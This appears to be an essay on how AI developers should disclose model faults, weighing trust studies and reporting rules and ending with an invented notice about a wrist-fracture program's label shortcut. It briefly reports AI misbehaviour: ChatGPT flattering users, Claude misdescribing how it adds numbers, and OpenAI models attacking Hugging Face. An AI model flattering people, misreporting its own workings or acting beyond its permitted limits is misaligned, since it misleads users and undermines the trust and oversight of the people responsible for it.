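In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. The paper reminded Moore (2018) of a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, but had no evidence for this. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

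The case for withholding information is weaker for AI failures than for climate science. Someone who loses trust in climate science after reading about a minor error may end up with false beliefs, because the science is sound. A shortcut in an AI model is a real fault, and users need to know about it to avoid its effects.

*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so dishonesty would be the best way to increase trust. The paper proposes solving this problem by teaching people that science is fallible. On O'Neill's view, the fall in trust may not be a problem, because people who hear true and relevant bad news should sometimes trust less.

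### Frank messages about vaccines and statistics

Experiments on vaccines show that openness about a product's bad features can reduce people's acceptance of it but increase their trust in the authorities that describe it. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague messages or open ones about a vaccine's good or bad features. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls the hesitancy that openness creates "reason-based", so authorities can still answer it with reasons.

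This suggests that a company should admit a fault plainly, but the situations differ. The vaccines worked well, so lower acceptance was harmful, whereas a hospital that uses a faulty model less may be making the right decision. The messages also concerned health authorities, and people may be less forgiving of a company that sold a product that failed.

A British trial tested whether people distrust a balanced message. The Communication Initiative reports that 2,928 adults each read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines, including a persuasive one adapted from the National Health Service website. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found the balanced message, which set out risks, benefits and uncertainties, no less trustworthy than the persuasive one. People with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found the balanced message slightly more trustworthy.

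Openness about uncertainty can do harm when it exaggerates the doubt. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped saying clearly that vaccines have no link with autism and began saying that a link could not be ruled out. In a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, some read the old text and others the new. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), people who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the agency less. Robert Böhm, who led the study, told LISAvienna that a statement of uncertainty should always come with a summary of the overall research and a clear recommendation for action.

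An AI developer could make a similar mistake by warning that its model "may contain other shortcuts". This is true of almost any model, so a buyer learns nothing about this one. The developer should say which other shortcuts it has looked for and what it found.

Expressing uncertainty as a numerical range seems to reduce trust less than expressing it in words. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range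 and 3.51 with the sentence, and only the sentence lowered trust significantly.

Van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments and found that giving a range reduced trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and barely reduced trust in its source. A verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. In their test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people.

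A researcher can therefore probably give a range for an AI system's error rate without losing much trust. But these experiments tested ranges around ordinary statistics, not around numbers that are bad news. Readers may also not notice how wide a range is. In another experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, so a report should explain what the range means for a decision.

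### Messages about AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less. For example, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output did not prevent the drop. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

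Disclosing AI use may not always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that some disclosures did not.

These results apply only partly to AI failures. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust in people who disclose using AI to a belief that they work in an unusual way and are less committed and less authentic. These reasons don't apply to a company that reports a fault in its own model, because it has not handed its work to a machine. It is more plausible that an AI company, too, would lose more trust if an outsider exposed the fault than if the company announced it.

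The most relevant experiment is in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which studied warnings about using chatbots for health information. All 500 participants viewed the same five sample conversations. For 116, the only warning was the familiar line "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read cards about specific risks, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it.

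Trust averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale among people who saw only the general line and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But people who read cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85 compared with 3.97, a difference that was not significant). Their written comments may explain why, since many said they would be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

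Some participants also read why the risks arise, for example because a chatbot generates text from probabilities and can't always trace its sources. This had no significant additional effect on trust or confidence. These causes are too general to show a user which answers to doubt, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from explaining more specific failures, such as reliance on a visible shortcut like a printed label.

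Among people who saw only the general line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Zhou and colleagues describe this as correcting miscalibrated trust, which is plausible but unproven because the experiment did not measure whether people accepted more right answers or fewer wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that nobody can say reliably how often a chatbot will cause harm, because people can ask it anything and its answers vary. A medical classifier usually has one task, so researchers can count its errors, and reports about it should include those counts.

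### The argument that disclosure is punished

Developers that published their models' misbehaviour in 2025 and 2026 attracted alarming headlines, and the European Commission asked two of them for more information. Competitors could conclude that saying nothing is safer. Schilke and Reimann similarly warn that a penalty for disclosing AI use at work can "incentivize concealment" and fall mainly on those who follow the rules.

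A company's financial incentive to disclose a fault depends on how likely an outsider is to find it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure costs the company $10 million in lost sales and legal fees. Hiding the fault costs nothing if nobody finds out and $25 million if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is p, hiding the fault costs an average of $25 million × p. A company that cares only about money will therefore stay silent when p is below 40%.

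There is some evidence that a failure does an organization more harm when someone else exposes it than when the organization discloses it. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments on companies with bad news. Consumers considered a company more trustworthy when it revealed the news itself than when a third party did. Cruise's omission gave California's regulator a second reason to suspend the company's permits.

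The risk of exposure gives developers little incentive to report a fault that outsiders are unlikely to find. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. But hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have discovered that Claude misdescribes how it adds numbers. The argument that punishment leads to silence is therefore most convincing for causes that only a developer's own researchers can find.

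It is hard to show that punishment has stopped anyone from reporting a fault, because a company that hides one leaves no public record of its decision. Bad press about its models' attack on Hugging Face did not stop OpenAI from publishing six more incidents. A fine from the Commission might have a stronger effect.

### Rules that make silence less attractive

Mandatory reporting makes hiding a fault more expensive. NHTSA's crash-reporting rule, for example, allowed the agency to fine Cruise for leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but the rule did not get Cruise to report this promptly.

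A rule like this also has to cover faults that developers discover in tests, because a shortcut may never cause a recognisable accident. If a program misses a broken bone, staff may treat it as an ordinary error. Companies may still lose trust when disclosure is compulsory, since Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed were trusted less whether they did so voluntarily or because they had to. The main advantage of compulsory disclosure is that less honest competitors have to report too.

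Aviation offers a model for making reporting less risky for the people who do it. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In Denmark, air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law protected them from punishment, and several hundred in the year after.

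The Danish figures are good evidence that people report more when they feel safe, but not that flying became safer. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. And aviation's protections for reporting mainly cover individuals, whereas a company that sells a faulty model has profited from it. Giving the company complete immunity could leave injured patients without compensation. A regulator could instead reduce its own fines for prompt and complete reports but leave patients free to sue. It could also follow the American example and have a separate agency collect the reports, since a company may hesitate to report to the body that can fine it.

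Security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish it later, often after 90 days. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero team reported that companies had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it sent them under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Project Zero is unusually skilled and well known, so other researchers may get slower replies.

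Obermeyer and colleagues also worked with Optum on a repair, but the two sides did not announce a deadline for changing the product.

Security disclosure practice needs one change when a medical AI model relies on a shortcut. The developer should immediately tell hospitals how to work around the fault, even if the full technical account comes later. Keeping a security flaw secret can protect users because attackers don't yet know about it, but a shortcut may harm patients without an attacker, every day that hospitals remain unaware of it. Retraining and testing a model can also take longer than the 90 days often allowed for fixing a security flaw.

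### One finding, written twice

WristRead is an invented program that looks for fractures in wrist X-rays. Its maker discovers that the program relies partly on the word "URGENT", which some emergency departments print on the image. A newspaper might report the finding like this:

An AI system that hospitals trust to find broken bones has been reading a label instead of the X-ray, and it misses one broken wrist in five.

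The company could instead publish this notice:

> WristRead 3.0 and 3.1 are more likely to report a fracture when the word "URGENT" appears on an X-ray. The company tested 2,000 adult X-rays from three hospitals, each with and without the label, and the label changed the answer for 120 of them, or 6% (95% confidence interval: 5% to 7%). With the label, the software missed 40 of 400 fractures (10%) and raised false alarms for 160 of 1,600 sound wrists (10%). Without it, the software missed 80 fractures (20%) and raised 80 false alarms (5%). The fault affects all hospitals that use either version, and those that do not print the label should expect the higher rate of missed fractures. Version 2 passed the same test. A "no fracture" answer should not replace or shorten a doctor's review of the X-ray. To repair the fault, the company trained version 3.2 on X-rays with the label added at random.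 In the same test, the label changed 4 of the new version's 2,000 answers. Version 3.2 misses about 14% of fractures and raises false alarms for about 6% of sound wrists. No outside team has checked the repair yet. The company tested two other printed labels and found no effect, but it does not know whether the fault harmed any patients or how it affects children's X-rays.

The newspaper's "one in five" is correct for X-rays without the label, but the article's second sentence is wrong, because WristRead still finds 80% of fractures in those X-rays. A doctor who believed the article might ignore all of WristRead's answers, including the many correct ones.

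The notice also includes the rise in missed fractures on X-rays with the label, from 10% with the old version to 14% with version 3.2, though the company might prefer to leave it out. The old version did better on these X-rays partly because it used the emergency staff's judgement that the case was urgent. A hospital that didn't know the reason might reject the repair.

The evidence for including each part of the notice varies in strength.

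| Part of the notice | Reason to include it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Ribeiro's students trusted a bad classifier less once they saw that it detected snow | Fairly direct, but nobody measured whether they would still accept its correct answers |
| Error counts with a range | van der Bles and colleagues found that ranges cost little trust | Good for ordinary statistics, untested for AI faults |
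| Separate rates for missed fractures and false alarms | The label reduces one and increases the other, so a single accuracy score would hide the change | Follows from the arithmetic |
| Versions and hospitals | Distrust of one AI system can spread to others, as Longoni and colleagues found | Judgement, since nobody has shown that naming versions limits the spread |
| What to do now | Many of Zhou and colleagues' participants became cautious without knowing what to check | Indirect, though they cite a review of 127 papers in which warnings about danger worked better with advice on how to respond |
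| Test results for the repair | In Pareek's experiment, a bare announcement of an update raised trust above its original level | Judgement that test results would prevent false reassurance |
| What remains unknown | Petersen and colleagues found that openness about drawbacks increased trust in health authorities | Indirect, because the experiments concerned vaccines |

Most newspaper readers won't see the full notice, so the company should also offer journalists a short, accurate version, such as "Wrist X-ray program relies partly on a printed label; update available". Before publishing either version, the company could test it, as the Copenhagen researchers advise for new messages. It might show the draft to 20 doctors who use WristRead and ask what they would do with an unlabelled X-ray that the program had marked "no fracture". If several said they would skip their own review, the company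 would need to rewrite its instructions.
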